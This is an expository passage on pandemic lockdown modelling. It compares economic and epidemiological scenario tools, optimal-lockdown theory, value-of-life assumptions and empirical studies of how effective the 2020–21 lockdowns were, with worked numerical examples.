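RAND's tool estimates the change in a state's gross income and puts no money value on deaths. It calculates this change with a computable general equilibrium model, in which households and firms trade with each other and prices adjust until supply matches demand. Strong and Welburn (2020), in *An Estimation of the Economic Costs of Social-Distancing Policies*, set the model's starting values from accounts of payments between industries and households in each state.

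This approach can capture effects that DAEDALUS misses. In RAND's *Balancing Public Health and Economic Effects of Physical Distancing* (2020), Welburn reported especially large losses in Indiana, Iowa and Wisconsin, which make many finished goods, because the policies directly reduced demand for those goods. The approach still attributes that fall in demand to the policy, so the problem of voluntary distancing remains. Strong and Welburn estimated only short-term effects and described their results as "rough order-of-magnitude estimates".

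Unemployment is another possible measure. Baqaee (2020) simulated a second wave in the United States from June 2020 and showed deaths by week, unemployment by month and GDP by quarter. The simulations compared locking down the economy again with keeping it largely open and relying on masks, distancing and limits on gatherings. Unemployment figures are easy for the public to understand, but they understate the economic loss in countries such as Britain, where the government paid firms to keep idle workers employed.

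The Stockholm Environment Institute offers software that links an epidemic model to a macroeconomic one and accounts for how global economic conditions, including international travel restrictions, affect a country's economy. It is mainly for planners in low- and middle-income countries, who can use its GDP projections in models of energy and water demand. It is therefore better suited to estimating how a pandemic will change a five-year plan than to making short-term decisions, such as whether to close restaurants the following week.

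The University of Melbourne's *Pandemic Tradeoffs* (2021) includes harms to health from the restrictions themselves. It covers 648 combinations of vaccine coverage, vaccine effectiveness and lockdown policy for the Australian state of Victoria. For each one, it shows infections, health spending, lost GDP and health-adjusted life-years, which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. The health loss includes depression, anxiety, self-harm, partner violence and road injuries. The two economic measures, health spending and GDP, don't include the income children will lose decades later.

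The tool also reports how often each policy performs best, both on health alone and on health and costs together, so users can see whether including costs changes the result. Users can choose only from the 648 scenarios that the researchers ran in advance.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey's *COVID policy simulator* (2020) is a spreadsheet that compares two scenarios the user chooses. In the model, people can take precautions on their own when deaths surge, so behaviour can change even in a scenario without a lockdown. The simulator evaluates each scenario with a conventional cost-benefit calculation, which uses the value of a statistical life, and with a measure of well-being that gives extra weight to the most disadvantaged.

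The extra weight matters because a lockdown's costs fall unevenly. Under one common way of weighting income, a loss of $1,000 counts four times as much for a household on $15,000 as for one on $60,000. If a lockdown costs waiters their wages while office workers keep their salaries, the fall in GDP understates the weighted loss. The same weighting raises the cost of letting the virus spread if it kills more poor people. Which effect is larger depends on the country, and the simulator is not precise enough to show which. Its page says the model is only loosely fitted to data and that nobody should use it for predictions.

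### The cost of the stricter regime in the worked example

In the country of ten million from the previous section, 37,600 people die when measures cut contacts by 50%, and 17,200 die when they cut contacts by 60%. The stricter measures save 20,400 lives. If the country has a GDP of $300 billion and the stricter measures close a further 5% of the economy for a year, they cost an extra $15 billion.

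Suppose also that each death means ten lost life-years and that a vaccine arrives before the measures end, preventing a second wave. The following table compares the value of the lives saved with the full $15 billion cost and with half of it, since voluntary distancing might have caused the other half anyway.

| Value of lives saved | Total gain | If the lockdown costs $15 billion | If it costs $7.5 billion |
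|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 per life-year (DAEDALUS software) | $6.1 billion | Stricter regime loses | Stricter regime loses |
| $60,000 per life-year | $12.2 billion | Stricter regime loses | Stricter regime wins |
| $150,000 per life-year (Doohan and colleagues) | $30.6 billion | Stricter regime wins | Stricter regime wins |
| $2 million per death | $40.8 billion | Stricter regime wins | Stricter regime wins |

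At a cost of $15 billion, the stricter regime breaks even if a life-year is valued at $73,500, or a death at $735,000. One of the two DAEDALUS valuations is above this threshold and the other is below it.

The last column holds the number of lives saved constant, which favors the stricter regime. If frightened people spend less under the looser regime, they probably meet fewer people too. Suppose their caution raises the cut in contacts from 50% to 55%. The looser regime then has about 29,000 deaths, and the stricter one saves only 11,800 lives. At $60,000 per life-year, the gain is $7.1 billion, so the stricter regime's $7.5 billion cost again exceeds its benefit, though only slightly. Voluntary distancing strengthens the case for a lockdown only if it reduces spending by a larger proportion than it reduces infections.

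Duration also matters because stricter measures slow an epidemic and may prolong it. If the extra closures had to last two years, they would cost $30 billion, which would almost exactly cancel the gain with each life-year valued at $150,000. If the stricter regime also closed schools for an extra 60 days, the lost schooling would add about $7.9 billion to the cost.

### One total or separate columns

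An advantage of a single total is that the user has to state how much a life is worth compared with lost income. Any choice between the two regimes implies a value, even if nobody states it. A government that picks the stricter one for $15 billion is paying $735,000 per death prevented, and it may be refusing to pay that much to prevent a death with a cancer drug or a safer road.

Strong, Shenvi and colleagues (2021), in *Building A Bayesian Decision Support System for Evaluating COVID-19 Countermeasure Strategies*, argue for putting health and economic effects on a common scale because they often move in opposite directions. Their method scores each policy on each outcome, then combines the scores into a weighted average, using weights set by the officials who make the decision.

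Suppose a strict policy scores 0.8 on health and 0.4 on the economy, while a loose one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The strict policy wins if officials give health more than 57% of the weight. Two ministers who disagree can then see whether they differ on the likely effects or on the weights, and whether the difference changes the decision. The method is harder to apply in practice because somebody has to produce the economic scores. Strong and colleagues left the economy out of their demonstration for simplicity.

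A single total can also make a value judgement look like a scientific result. IPS News' *The value of lives saved by social distancing outweighs the costs* reports a study that put the net benefit of social distancing in the United States at $5.2 trillion. The article says that the estimate changes with the assumptions, but the total alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the value assigned to a life. A reader who would use a lower value has to redo the calculation.

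A tool that reports deaths and economic costs in separate columns leaves the user to weigh one against the other. RAND's *Relaxing COVID-19 Restrictions Presents Stark Health and Economic Choices* (2020) describes some states as reopening for economic gains despite more illness and deaths, and others as accepting a longer period of economic pain for a healthier population. RAND's tool shows the health and economic effects of each choice but does not rank them.

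Comparing two policies doesn't require a dollar value for life if one saves more life and costs less. Boloori and Saghafian's *Health and Economic Impacts of Lockdown Policies in the Early Stage* reports such a case for American states from March to June 2020, using phone-location data to estimate compliance with restrictions. Compared with no intervention, the states' actual policies saved 41,285 quality-adjusted life-years per 100,000 people and cost $164 million. Longer lockdowns would have saved 44,909 and cost $117 million. The extra restrictions could lower the total cost because it included hospital care and the income that infected people lose in quarantine, as well as the income lost to the lockdown.

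Those health gains, 0.41 years of healthy life per resident, look too large. In the worked example, an epidemic with no measures kills 65,200 people, a loss of about 0.065 life-years per person in the population if each person who dies loses ten years. Counting illness as well as death would raise that figure, but probably not sixfold. The listed costs also omit lost schooling, so longer lockdowns may not be better on both measures.

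Separate columns work less well when every policy involves a trade-off, as in the worked example, because the user still has to compare 20,400 lives with $15 billion. A tool could help by printing the break-even value, $735,000 per prevented death, beside the columns. The user would then only need to decide whether preventing a death is worth more or less than that.

In *Optimizing social and economic activity while containing SARS-CoV-2 transmission using DAEDALUS*, Haw, Forchini and colleagues presented the original version of DAEDALUS, which looked only for the least costly closures that kept infections under control. It neither combined health and economic losses into one total nor left users to choose freely between them. Users of such a model set a health limit, such as the number of hospital beds, and don't enter a value for a life, but the limit implies one. If relaxing the limit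 slightly would add $1 million of output and cause two more deaths, a government that keeps it implicitly values each life at $500,000 or more.

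## What theory says about the best lockdown

A user who compares two lockdown policies learns which is better, but a policy they didn't enter might be better than both. Economists instead specify what a lockdown should achieve, have a computer search the possible paths of restrictions for the best one, and then change the assumptions to see when the answer changes. The models are crude, but this exercise shows which assumptions matter most in any comparison of lockdowns.

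### The planner's problem

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, imagine a planner who controls one thing, the share L of people under lockdown, and can change it at any time. The planner chooses L to minimise the sum over time of:

e^(−(r+ν)t) × [w × L × (S + I) + V × δ × I]

S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population. People under lockdown produce nothing and everyone else produces w, so the first term in the brackets is lost output. Recovered people keep working because a test shows that they are immune. V is the value of preventing a death and δ (delta) is the rate at which infected people die, so the second term is the value of the lives lost. The factor in front gives later losses less weight, partly because of a 5% interest rate, r, and partly because a vaccine and a cure may arrive first. They arrive at rate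 ν (nu), set so that the average wait is a year and a half.

The planner cannot choose the number of deaths directly, because it follows from the epidemic equations:

- dS/dt = −β(1 − θL)²SI
- dI/dt = β(1 − θL)²SI − γI

θ (theta) is the effectiveness of the lockdown. The square appears because a lockdown keeps both susceptible and infected people at home, so if half of each group vanished from public life, meetings between them would fall to a quarter. In the worked example with an R0 of 2.87, this rule would bring R to 0.72, while a tool that simply halves transmission would leave it at 1.44. Doohan and colleagues use the squared rule for contacts between colleagues and the proportional one for contacts between customers and staff.

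Alvarez and his co-authors set R0 at 3.6 and started with 1% of the population infected. The best lockdown begins two weeks later, covers 60% of the population within another ten days or so, and ends after about four months. It prevents the deaths of about 0.8% of the population and costs 8% of a year's GDP. With deaths included, the total loss is about 30% of a year's GDP, compared with 38% if the government does nothing.

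These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the fatality rate rises as hospitals fill up. In the model, it rises from 1% when few people are infected to 3% when 40% of the population is infected at once. When the rate is held at 1%, the best policy is no lockdown.

The model allows at most 70% of people to be under lockdown, and a lockdown is only half effective, so the strictest one leaves R at about 1.5. The epidemic still spreads, but it would infect about 60% of people instead of 97%. At a fatality rate of 1%, that saves 0.37% of the population. With each life valued at 20 times annual GDP per head, the gain is about 7.5% of a year's GDP, which pays for roughly 40 days of the strictest lockdown. The epidemic lasts much longer than that, so a lockdown is worthwhile in this model mainly because it keeps hospitals from overflowing.

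A more effective lockdown would change this calculation, and Alvarez, Argente and Lippi write that they have no hard evidence for their value of θ. In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (2021), the best lockdown covers almost 50% of the population after a month, down from 60% in an earlier version.

### The value of a death prevented

The working paper also shows how the best lockdown changes with V. The losses below are percentages of one year's GDP and include the value of the deaths.

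| Value of preventing a death, as a multiple of GDP per head | Value in the United States | Best lockdown | Loss with it | Loss with no lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.65 million | About 50 days | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | $1.3 million | About 4 months | 30% | 38% |
| 30 | $1.95 million | Just over 6 months | 40% | 56% |
| 80 | $5.2 million | Maximum strength for about 8 months | 74% | 150% |
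| 140 | $9.1 million | Maximum strength for about 10 months | 114% | 264% |

If each death means ten lost years of life, the two DAEDALUS valuations from the previous section put the value of preventing a death at 10 times GDP per head in the software and about 50 times in the study by Doohan and colleagues, for the example country with $30,000 per head. In this table, the best lockdown would last seven weeks at the first value and more than six months at the second.

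Dividing the planner's objective by w leaves V and w only as the ratio V/w. In this model, a rich country and a poor one with the same epidemic and the same ratio should therefore lock down in the same way.

### Stricter rules for older people

COVID-19 kills mostly old people, so a lockdown that treats all adults alike imposes large costs on people who face little risk. *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) divides adults into ages 20–49, 50–64 and 65 and over, with fatality rates of 0.1%, 1% and 6%. It assumes that people under lockdown produce 40% of their normal output, that a full lockdown cuts a person's contacts by 75%, and that a vaccine arrives after a year and a half.

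They then solved the planner's problem for many assumed values of a life. Each value gives one best policy, and together these policies form a trade-off frontier along which deaths can fall only at a higher economic cost.

| Policy | Economic loss if deaths stay at 0.1% of adults | Deaths if the economic loss stays at 10% of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules for all adults | 25.9% of a year's GDP | 0.72% of adults |
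| Stricter rules for over-65s | 17.6% | 0.27% |

In a country with ten million adults, stricter rules for the old would save about 45,000 lives without raising the economic cost. Separate rules for the young and the middle-aged would add almost no further benefit. In the version that keeps deaths low, younger people still need a fairly long lockdown, because older people have contact with them even during their own lockdown.

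Targeting can increase deaths. If the planner places the same value on life that justified the strict uniform policy, deaths rise from 0.1% to 0.26% of adults when targeting becomes available, and the economic loss falls by more than half. Preventing the last few deaths requires giving up more output under targeted rules than under uniform ones, so the planner uses most of the gain from targeting to reduce the economic loss.

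In DAEDALUS Explore, school and business closures switch on and off with hospital occupancy. When Acemoglu and his co-authors imposed a hard limit on intensive-care beds, the best policy did not switch on and off. The best of the dashboard's four responses may therefore still be some way from the best possible one.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues released their working paper with an online tool for experimenting with responses, according to Perrotta Berlin's *Optimally Targeted Lockdown* (2020). In their slides, *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, they call the work "not a literal policy prescription".

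### Why a mandate can help when people are already careful

The models so far assume that people change their behaviour only when the government orders it. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, let people decide how much to spend and work, knowing that both can expose them to the virus. New infections in each period are:

a × (spending by susceptible people × spending by infected people) + b × (hours worked by susceptible people × hours worked by infected people) + c × S × I

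The last term covers contacts unrelated to shopping or work, such as meeting a neighbour.

In an ordinary epidemic model, 60% of Americans catch the virus and a million die. If people in the model can react to the epidemic, deaths are lower, at 890,000, but consumption in the first year falls by 4.7% instead of 0.7%.

People still take too little care from society's point of view, because they weigh the risk to themselves but not the risk they pose to others. Economists call this cost to others an externality. Suppose a young woman has a 1% chance of catching the virus at a bar and a 0.1% chance of dying if she does. If a life is valued at $5 million, the risk to her costs $50. If she would infect 1.4 others on average, each with a 0.7% chance of dying, the risk to them costs $490. She goes if the evening is worth $100 to her, although the total cost is $540. The externality is smaller if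 the people she infects would have caught the virus later anyway, so theorists find a stronger case for restrictions when a vaccine may arrive soon.

In the economists' model, infected people cause most of the problem because they no longer fear infection and so have little reason to stay at home. The government cannot tell them apart from everyone else, so it restricts everyone, which the model represents as a tax on consumption.

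In the fullest version of the model, hospitals can fill up and a vaccine or treatment may appear. Without restrictions, consumption falls by about 7% in the first year and 0.40% of the population dies. Under the best restrictions, consumption falls by 22%, about 15 percentage points more, and 0.26% of the population dies, which means about half a million fewer American deaths.

Saving half a million lives, or 0.14% of the population, lowers consumption by 15 percentage points. That comes to about 107 years of average consumption per life saved, counting only the first year's losses. A planner who valued a life at 20 years of GDP per head would not accept that cost. However, these figures are for the worst case, in which no vaccine or treatment ever arrives, and the planner accepts the recession partly in the hope of one.

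If the government could identify infected people and keep only them at home, the model predicts almost no recession and very few deaths. Testing is therefore worth far more than fine-tuning a general lockdown, provided that people accept the isolation.

Voluntary caution can also shorten the best lockdown. In Bayraktar, Cohen and Nellis (2020), *A Macroeconomic SIR Model for COVID-19*, people become more careful as infections rise. In an extreme case, where caution would cut transmission by 95% once 30% of people are infected, the best lockdown for people under 65 lasts less than a month. Caution has no cost in that model, but it deepens the recession in the model by Eichenbaum and his co-authors. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a policy can weaken caution. For example, people may take more risks once widespread testing makes them feel safe.

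### Burundi, India and the United States

Devendra and Kandhway (2022) solved a planner's problem for three countries at different income levels in *Optimal Lockdown to Manage an Epidemic*. In their model, economic value depends on the number of contacts between people. The first contacts a lockdown removes cost little because many are purely social.

The best policy was almost no lockdown for Burundi and a partial one for the United States, across a wide range of values placed on a life. For India, the best policy moved from a partial lockdown to an almost full one as that value rose. The paper attributes these differences to the size of the economies, with Burundi's too weak to bear a lockdown and America's too big to shut down completely.

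Their inputs suggest a simpler explanation:

| Country | GDP per head | Value of a death prevented | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | $261 | $467 | 1.8 |
| United States | $65,000 | $350,000 | 5.4 |
| India | $2,101 | $30,000 | 14.3 |

The strictness of the best lockdown follows the ratio in the last column, not income. Each country's ratio comes from a separate study, and the studies may not be comparable. Under Doohan and colleagues' formula, the ratio would be about 240 in both Burundi and India and 180 in the United States, so the case for a lockdown in Burundi would be much more like the case in India.

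Two other assumptions bias the estimated cost of deaths in opposite directions. The paper assumes that each person who dies loses 20 years of life, but it divides the value of a life by 20 and so counts only one of those years. It also assumes that 3% of infected people die, which is too high because 3% is a case fatality rate.

Devendra and Kandhway note that their results match events, since India imposed a national lockdown in 2020 and the other two countries did not. The match is weak support for the model, because most American states issued their own stay-at-home orders. Even a perfect match would show only that the model reproduces governments' choices, which may have been poor.

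### Switching between closure strategies

Most of the theory concerns rich countries. Doohan and colleagues found 46 earlier modelling studies of restrictions in hypothetical pandemics, and only three covered low- or middle-income countries. None estimated the long-term cost of lost learning.

A 2026 preprint by Doohan and colleagues compares four fixed strategies and does not search for an optimal one. It projects average losses of 1.9% to 288% of annual GDP in high-income countries and 2.9% to 440% in low- and lower-middle-income ones, depending on the disease. The choice of strategy therefore matters most for severe diseases, where the potential losses are much larger.

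They also compared the costs and benefits of switching from one strategy to another, counting the extra lost output and schooling as the cost and the life-years saved as the benefit. For a virus like the original COVID-19 in high-income countries, their averages imply that moving from no closures to business closures saves about $3.40 worth of life-years for each dollar lost, though a few very deadly outbreaks largely determine that average.

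Closing and reopening both schools and businesses as the epidemic changes usually works better than keeping schools shut throughout. But long school closures may be the better choice for a government that lacks the money or political support to close businesses. The planner's problem leaves out these practical limits because it assumes the planner can always carry out the best policy.

### Programs that search for a policy

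Solving the planner's problem exactly becomes impractical once a government can choose among dozens of measures in many places. From 2020, several groups used machine learning to search for good policies instead.

Researchers at the technology company Cognizant trained a neural network on past cases and restrictions to predict how a policy would affect cases. They then evolved other networks to prescribe policies, repeatedly copying and altering the ones whose policies combined few predicted cases with light restrictions. This produced a range of policies, from stricter ones with fewer predicted cases to looser ones with more, from which an official could choose. Cognizant and the XPRIZE Foundation opened the task to other teams in the Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020–21.

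Salesforce, a software company, applied its AI Economist to the pandemic. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at two levels. One program learns a policy while simulated people or organisations learn how to respond to it. Before release, the company commissioned an ethics review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* lists the five risks that the reviewers found:

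- Policymakers might use the simulation for real decisions.
- Others might use it for purposes it was not built for.
- People might rely too heavily on its results because they look precise and objective.
- Officials might adjust the settings until they get the policy they already wanted.
- Someone might apply the code to another country or disease without suitable data.

Salesforce responded by removing the interactive controls from its public website, so visitors could read the findings but not choose their own trade-off. It also required anyone who wanted the code to give their name, state how they intended to use it, and accept a code of conduct. The company called the project a proof of concept and said the simulations were not designed to inform real policy.

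Later programs optimized lockdowns in finer detail. Neary, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale heterogeneous optimal lockdown control for COVID-19 using geographic information*, set separate visitor limits for six types of site, such as restaurants and pharmacies, in each district of six American metropolitan areas. In their model, these policies led to up to 45% fewer deaths over 100 days than three simpler lockdowns and were also less severe. However, the model assumes that all transmission happens at those six types of site, which leaves out homes, schools and offices. It also doesn't count deaths after day 100, so policies aren't penalized for causing a later second wave.

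By 2026 language models had begun to propose policies, as in the EpiWorld system described earlier. With or without a language model, a program that searches for the policy with the best projected result may select one whose effect the simulation overestimates. For example, if the simulation doubles the real effect of gym closures, the program will tend to select them. A person who tests a few policies chosen for other reasons is less likely to pick one that the simulation gets badly wrong.

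### Ethical choices inside the parameters

Vanadia and Shaw (2022) object in *Utilitarianism on the front lines* that such models contain ethical assumptions that policymakers may not notice. Their main example is the model by Alvarez and his co-authors, which takes its benchmark value of life from work by Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. In that benchmark, a life-year is worth three times annual consumption, a typical victim loses ten years, and consumption is two-thirds of GDP, so a death costs 3 × 10 × 2/3, or 20 times annual GDP per head.

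Vanadia and Shaw point out that this valuation is utilitarian, because it judges a policy by adding up everyone's gains and losses. In its common form, it also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as Fleurbaey's simulator does, could change which lockdown is best for the same epidemic. Vanadia and Shaw grant that a hidden assumption may be appropriate, but argue that nobody can judge whether it is without knowing about it.

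The objection is only partly fair to Alvarez and his co-authors, who explain the 20 in a footnote and test values from 10 to 140. It is stronger against assumptions built into the form of the equations. *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) models a planner who maximises the satisfaction that living people get from consumption and work until the simulation ends. In the first version of the model, a person who dies drops out of the sum, so the years they would have lived after the end date have no value. Adding a separate penalty for deaths made the best lockdown stricter. A reader could easily miss the original assumption because no parameter represents it.

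Defenders of these models usually argue that governments make the same ethical choices without a model, only less openly, since any choice between lockdowns implies a value of life. In the study by Acemoglu and his co-authors, the strict uniform lockdown implies a value of about $3.8 million for a young adult's life, and the looser one $2.8 million. Without the model, critics of a government's choice would not have these figures to dispute.

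This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an unexplained decision, but it applies only to the losses that the model includes. Acemoglu and colleagues at first measured the cost of confining older people by their lost output, which is small because most of them are retired. They then added a personal cost of confinement for every age group, equal to 30% of a younger worker's wage. Targeting still brought similar gains, but they could test this only because someone had noticed the missing cost.

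## What real lockdowns did to deaths and to the economy

Every scenario tool needs an estimate of how well a lockdown works, but Alvarez and his co-authors had no hard evidence for one. A tool that also projects economic losses needs an estimate of how much output a lockdown destroys beyond what fear of the virus would have destroyed anyway. No government imposed lockdowns at random, so researchers have had to estimate both figures from differences between places and between weeks.

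### Eleven European countries in spring 2020

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known estimate in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used deaths rather than confirmed cases because most countries tested few people in March 2020 and kept changing whom they tested. From daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May, they estimated daily infections and then R, using assumptions about the infection fatality rate and the delay between infection and death.

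On average, R fell from about 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 82%. The researchers attributed nearly all of it to lockdown, which they estimated cut R by 81% (95% range 75% to 87%). To estimate the lives saved, they reran the model with R fixed at its starting value, which produced 3.1 million more deaths.

By their estimate, 12 to 15 million people had caught the virus by then, or 3.2% to 4.0% of the population, which implies a population of about 375 million. At an infection fatality rate of 1%, 3.1 million deaths would require 310 million infections. In the scenario without measures, more than four-fifths of the population therefore catches the virus by early May, and people do not reduce their contacts as deaths rise.

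Flaxman and colleagues described this scenario as "illustrative only". They wrote that it overstates deaths by ignoring that people would have become more careful without an order, and understates them by leaving out the effect of overfull hospitals. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said simply that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives in these countries".

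Other methods confirm the fall in R. A study of French hospital records estimated R at 0.67, compared with 0.68 in the model. Germany's public health institute estimated it at 0.76 from reported cases, compared with 0.71 in the model.

The cause of the fall is much less certain. The model lets R change only on days when a government introduces a measure. If people cut their contacts a little more each day through March, the model still has to fit the whole decline into a few sudden drops, which it attributes to the measures. In a commentary also titled *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) called this reasoning circular.

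Sweden had no lockdown, but R fell below 1 there too. The model includes an extra country-specific effect for the last measure each country introduced, which in Sweden was a ban on public events. It therefore attributes a 71% cut in R to the ban in Sweden, but less than 2% in the other ten countries. If the same code is run with school closures or distancing advice as Sweden's last measure, it attributes most of the effect to that measure instead.

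Kuhbandner and Homburg went further, concluding from British deaths that the lockdown of 23 March was superfluous and had no visible effect. Half of the people who die do so within about 23 days of infection, so any effect should have begun to show in mid-April. The daily growth factor of deaths had fallen steadily from 1.54 to 0.97 before then.

Their evidence does not support that conclusion. The time from infection to death varies widely, so even a sudden fall in infections produces a gradual slowdown in deaths. A growth factor of 1.54 means that deaths double every 1.6 days, which is much faster than the virus spreads. The earliest figures therefore probably reflect hospitals learning to recognise COVID-19 as well as the epidemic itself. Growing immunity cannot explain much of the decline, because infecting 4% of people lowers R by only about 4%. Voluntary distancing could explain part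 of it, but British death figures alone are not enough to tell how much.

### One measure at a time

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) draws on more variation, with data from 41 countries between 22 January and 30 May 2020. Each country's data end when its government first lifted a measure. Two researchers independently looked up the date of every measure. Like Covid-19 Scenarios, the model multiplies R0 by the share of transmission that remains under each measure, but it estimates those shares from cases and deaths and lets them vary between countries.

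Estimating each measure's effect separately works only if countries introduced the measures in different orders. For an average pair of measures, the data contain 504 days, summed over countries, when one was in force without the other.

Limiting gatherings to ten people cut R by 42%, and closing schools and universities cut it by 38%. Closing high-risk businesses such as bars and gyms cut it by 18%, and closing most nonessential businesses cut it by 27%. Adding a stay-at-home order to all the other measures cut it by a further 13%.

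The average R0 was 3.3. Closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would bring R to 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or 0.97. Closing most other nonessential businesses would lower it to 0.87, and a stay-at-home order to 0.75. Together, these measures would cut R by 77%, close to the 82% that Flaxman and colleagues found.

The two studies therefore agree about the package but define "lockdown" differently. Jan K, who started the Epidemic Forecasting project that led to the second study, thinks using one word for both the package and the stay-at-home order may have encouraged people to believe that the only choices were lockdown or nothing.

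The ambiguity can also mislead users of a tool that has a box for each measure. If someone enters the figures above for schools, gatherings and businesses, and 81% for a stay-at-home order, the tool would calculate an R of 0.16 instead of 0.75.

Brauner and colleagues classed the effect of a stay-at-home order as small, but it could roughly halve the time schools and businesses have to stay closed. If each round of infection takes five days, infections take about 80 days to fall by 90% without the order, at an R of 0.87, and about 41 days with it, at an R of 0.75. The estimated effect on R is very uncertain, ranging from a 5% increase to a 31% cut.

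They tested their results under 206 alternative sets of assumptions. The stay-at-home order had an effect below 17.5% in 96% of them, and closing schools and universities had an effect above 35% in 96%. The model also made reasonable forecasts up to two months ahead for countries whose data it had not used. A second team ran the same data through its own model in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking. The ranking of measures is therefore more reliable than the sizes of their effects.

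Voluntary distancing remains a problem for these estimates. Most countries closed schools early, and the closures may have cut transmission partly by frightening adults into keeping their distance. Brauner and colleagues left each measure out of the model in turn, to mimic influences they had not recorded, and checked how the results changed. The estimates were stable, but the researchers acknowledge that this check cannot give certainty.

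The Epidemic Forecasting project put the estimates into an online calculator that let users pick measures, change R0 and adjust the effects to local conditions. Its default figures, unlike those of the sliders described earlier, came from data on real lockdowns.

### The same measures a few months later

*Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) covers 17 measures in 114 regions of seven European countries between August 2020 and January 2021. Governments spaced out their measures more in this period than in the first wave, with 23% of measures in a typical region starting within the same ten days, down from 83%. The model lets R drift for reasons unrelated to any measure, unlike the model of Flaxman and colleagues.

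| Measure | Cut in R, first wave (Brauner and colleagues) | Cut in R, second wave (Sharma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 7% |
| Limiting gatherings | 42% (ten people at most) | 26% (complete ban) |
| Closing most nonessential businesses | 27% | 35% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | Not estimated |
| Night-time curfew | Not estimated | 13% |
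| Stricter mask rules | Not estimated | 12% |
| All measures in the study | 77% | 66% |

The strictest set of measures each region used cut R by 56% on average. Sharma and colleagues think the effect was smaller mainly because people and organisations were already taking precautions. In British surveys, 14% of people avoided crowded places on 1 March 2020, and about two-thirds did from August onwards. Schools had reopened with smaller groups, testing and better ventilation, so closing them prevented fewer infections.

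A tool therefore can't assume that a measure always has the same effect. The second wave began from an R of about 1.7. A 56% cut brings that to 0.75, while the first-wave cut of 77% would bring it to 0.39. If each round of infection takes five days, infections fall to a tenth in 40 days at an R of 0.75 and in 12 days at 0.39. A government that planned its second lockdown with the first-wave figure would have expected infections to fall more than three times as fast as they did.

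Sharma and colleagues tested this on the third wave, using data from six countries between January and May 2021. First-wave estimates overstated the changes in R by 18 percentage points on average, and second-wave estimates by 2. The test is imperfect because the more contagious Alpha variant was spreading at the same time. For a tool like DAEDALUS Explore, which simulates a new disease in a population that takes no precautions, first-wave estimates suit the opening months and later estimates suit the months after that.

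### Comparing places with different rules

Economists have mostly used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in deaths in places that imposed a measure and subtracts the change in places that did not. If people became equally careful in both groups, the effect of that caution cancels out and only the effect of the measure remains.

Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, combined the results of such studies for spring 2020. Of the 19,646 studies they found, 32 were eligible and 22 had results they could convert to a common scale. Eight of these used an index of how strict governments' rules were, and their weighted average was 3.2% fewer COVID-19 deaths, or about 6,000 in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. In the other 14, which looked at individual measures, business closures lowered deaths by 7.5%, school closures by 5.9% and stay-at-home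 orders by 2.0%, while limits on gatherings raised them by 5.9%. Weighted by how widely governments used each measure, these effects add up to 10.7% fewer deaths.

These effects are much smaller than the epidemiologists' estimates. In the worked example with a 50% cut in contacts, a stay-at-home order that lowers R by a further 13% would reduce deaths by 31%, from 37,600 to about 25,900. Herby and colleagues estimate a 2.0% reduction in deaths for the same kind of order.

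The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that promotes free markets, published *Did Lockdowns Work?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023), a longer version of a preprint from early 2022. The preprint had drawn heavy criticism. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a preprint looking at the impact of lockdowns*, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College said that it "does not significantly advance our understanding" of which measures worked best.

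Herby and colleagues count any compulsory measure as a lockdown. According to PolitiFact, Ferguson pointed out that by this definition Britain would have been in permanent lockdown, because it still required infected people to isolate. Samir Bhatt, who worked on the 11-country study, objected in AJMC's *Controversial Paper Claims COVID-19 "Lockdowns" Had Little Public Health Effect* (2022) that a mask rule would count too.

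The comparison behind the 3.2% matters more than the definition. Herby and colleagues compared the average strictness of spring 2020 with a policy of official recommendations only, rather than with no policy. They accept that the result may mean only that the mildest lockdowns did almost as much as the strict ones. The 3.2% is therefore an estimate of the effect of extra strictness, and a tool that used it as the effect of having any policy would understate that effect.

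The review excluded every study of a single place and every study that used an epidemic model to estimate what would have happened without a lockdown, including that of Flaxman and colleagues. Excluding the modelled estimates is reasonable, since most of them ignore voluntary distancing. Cochrane Austria noted in its assessment of the 2022 version that the selection criteria concentrate on what to exclude.

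Excluding studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns has larger consequences. Herby and colleagues decided on this exclusion in September 2021 but mistakenly left it out of their published protocol. They reasoned that such studies would overstate the effect of the average lockdown, because many lockdowns came late. But the exclusion also makes their average a poor guide to the effect of an early lockdown. Yet in UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton used the 3% figure to dismiss the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives in England.

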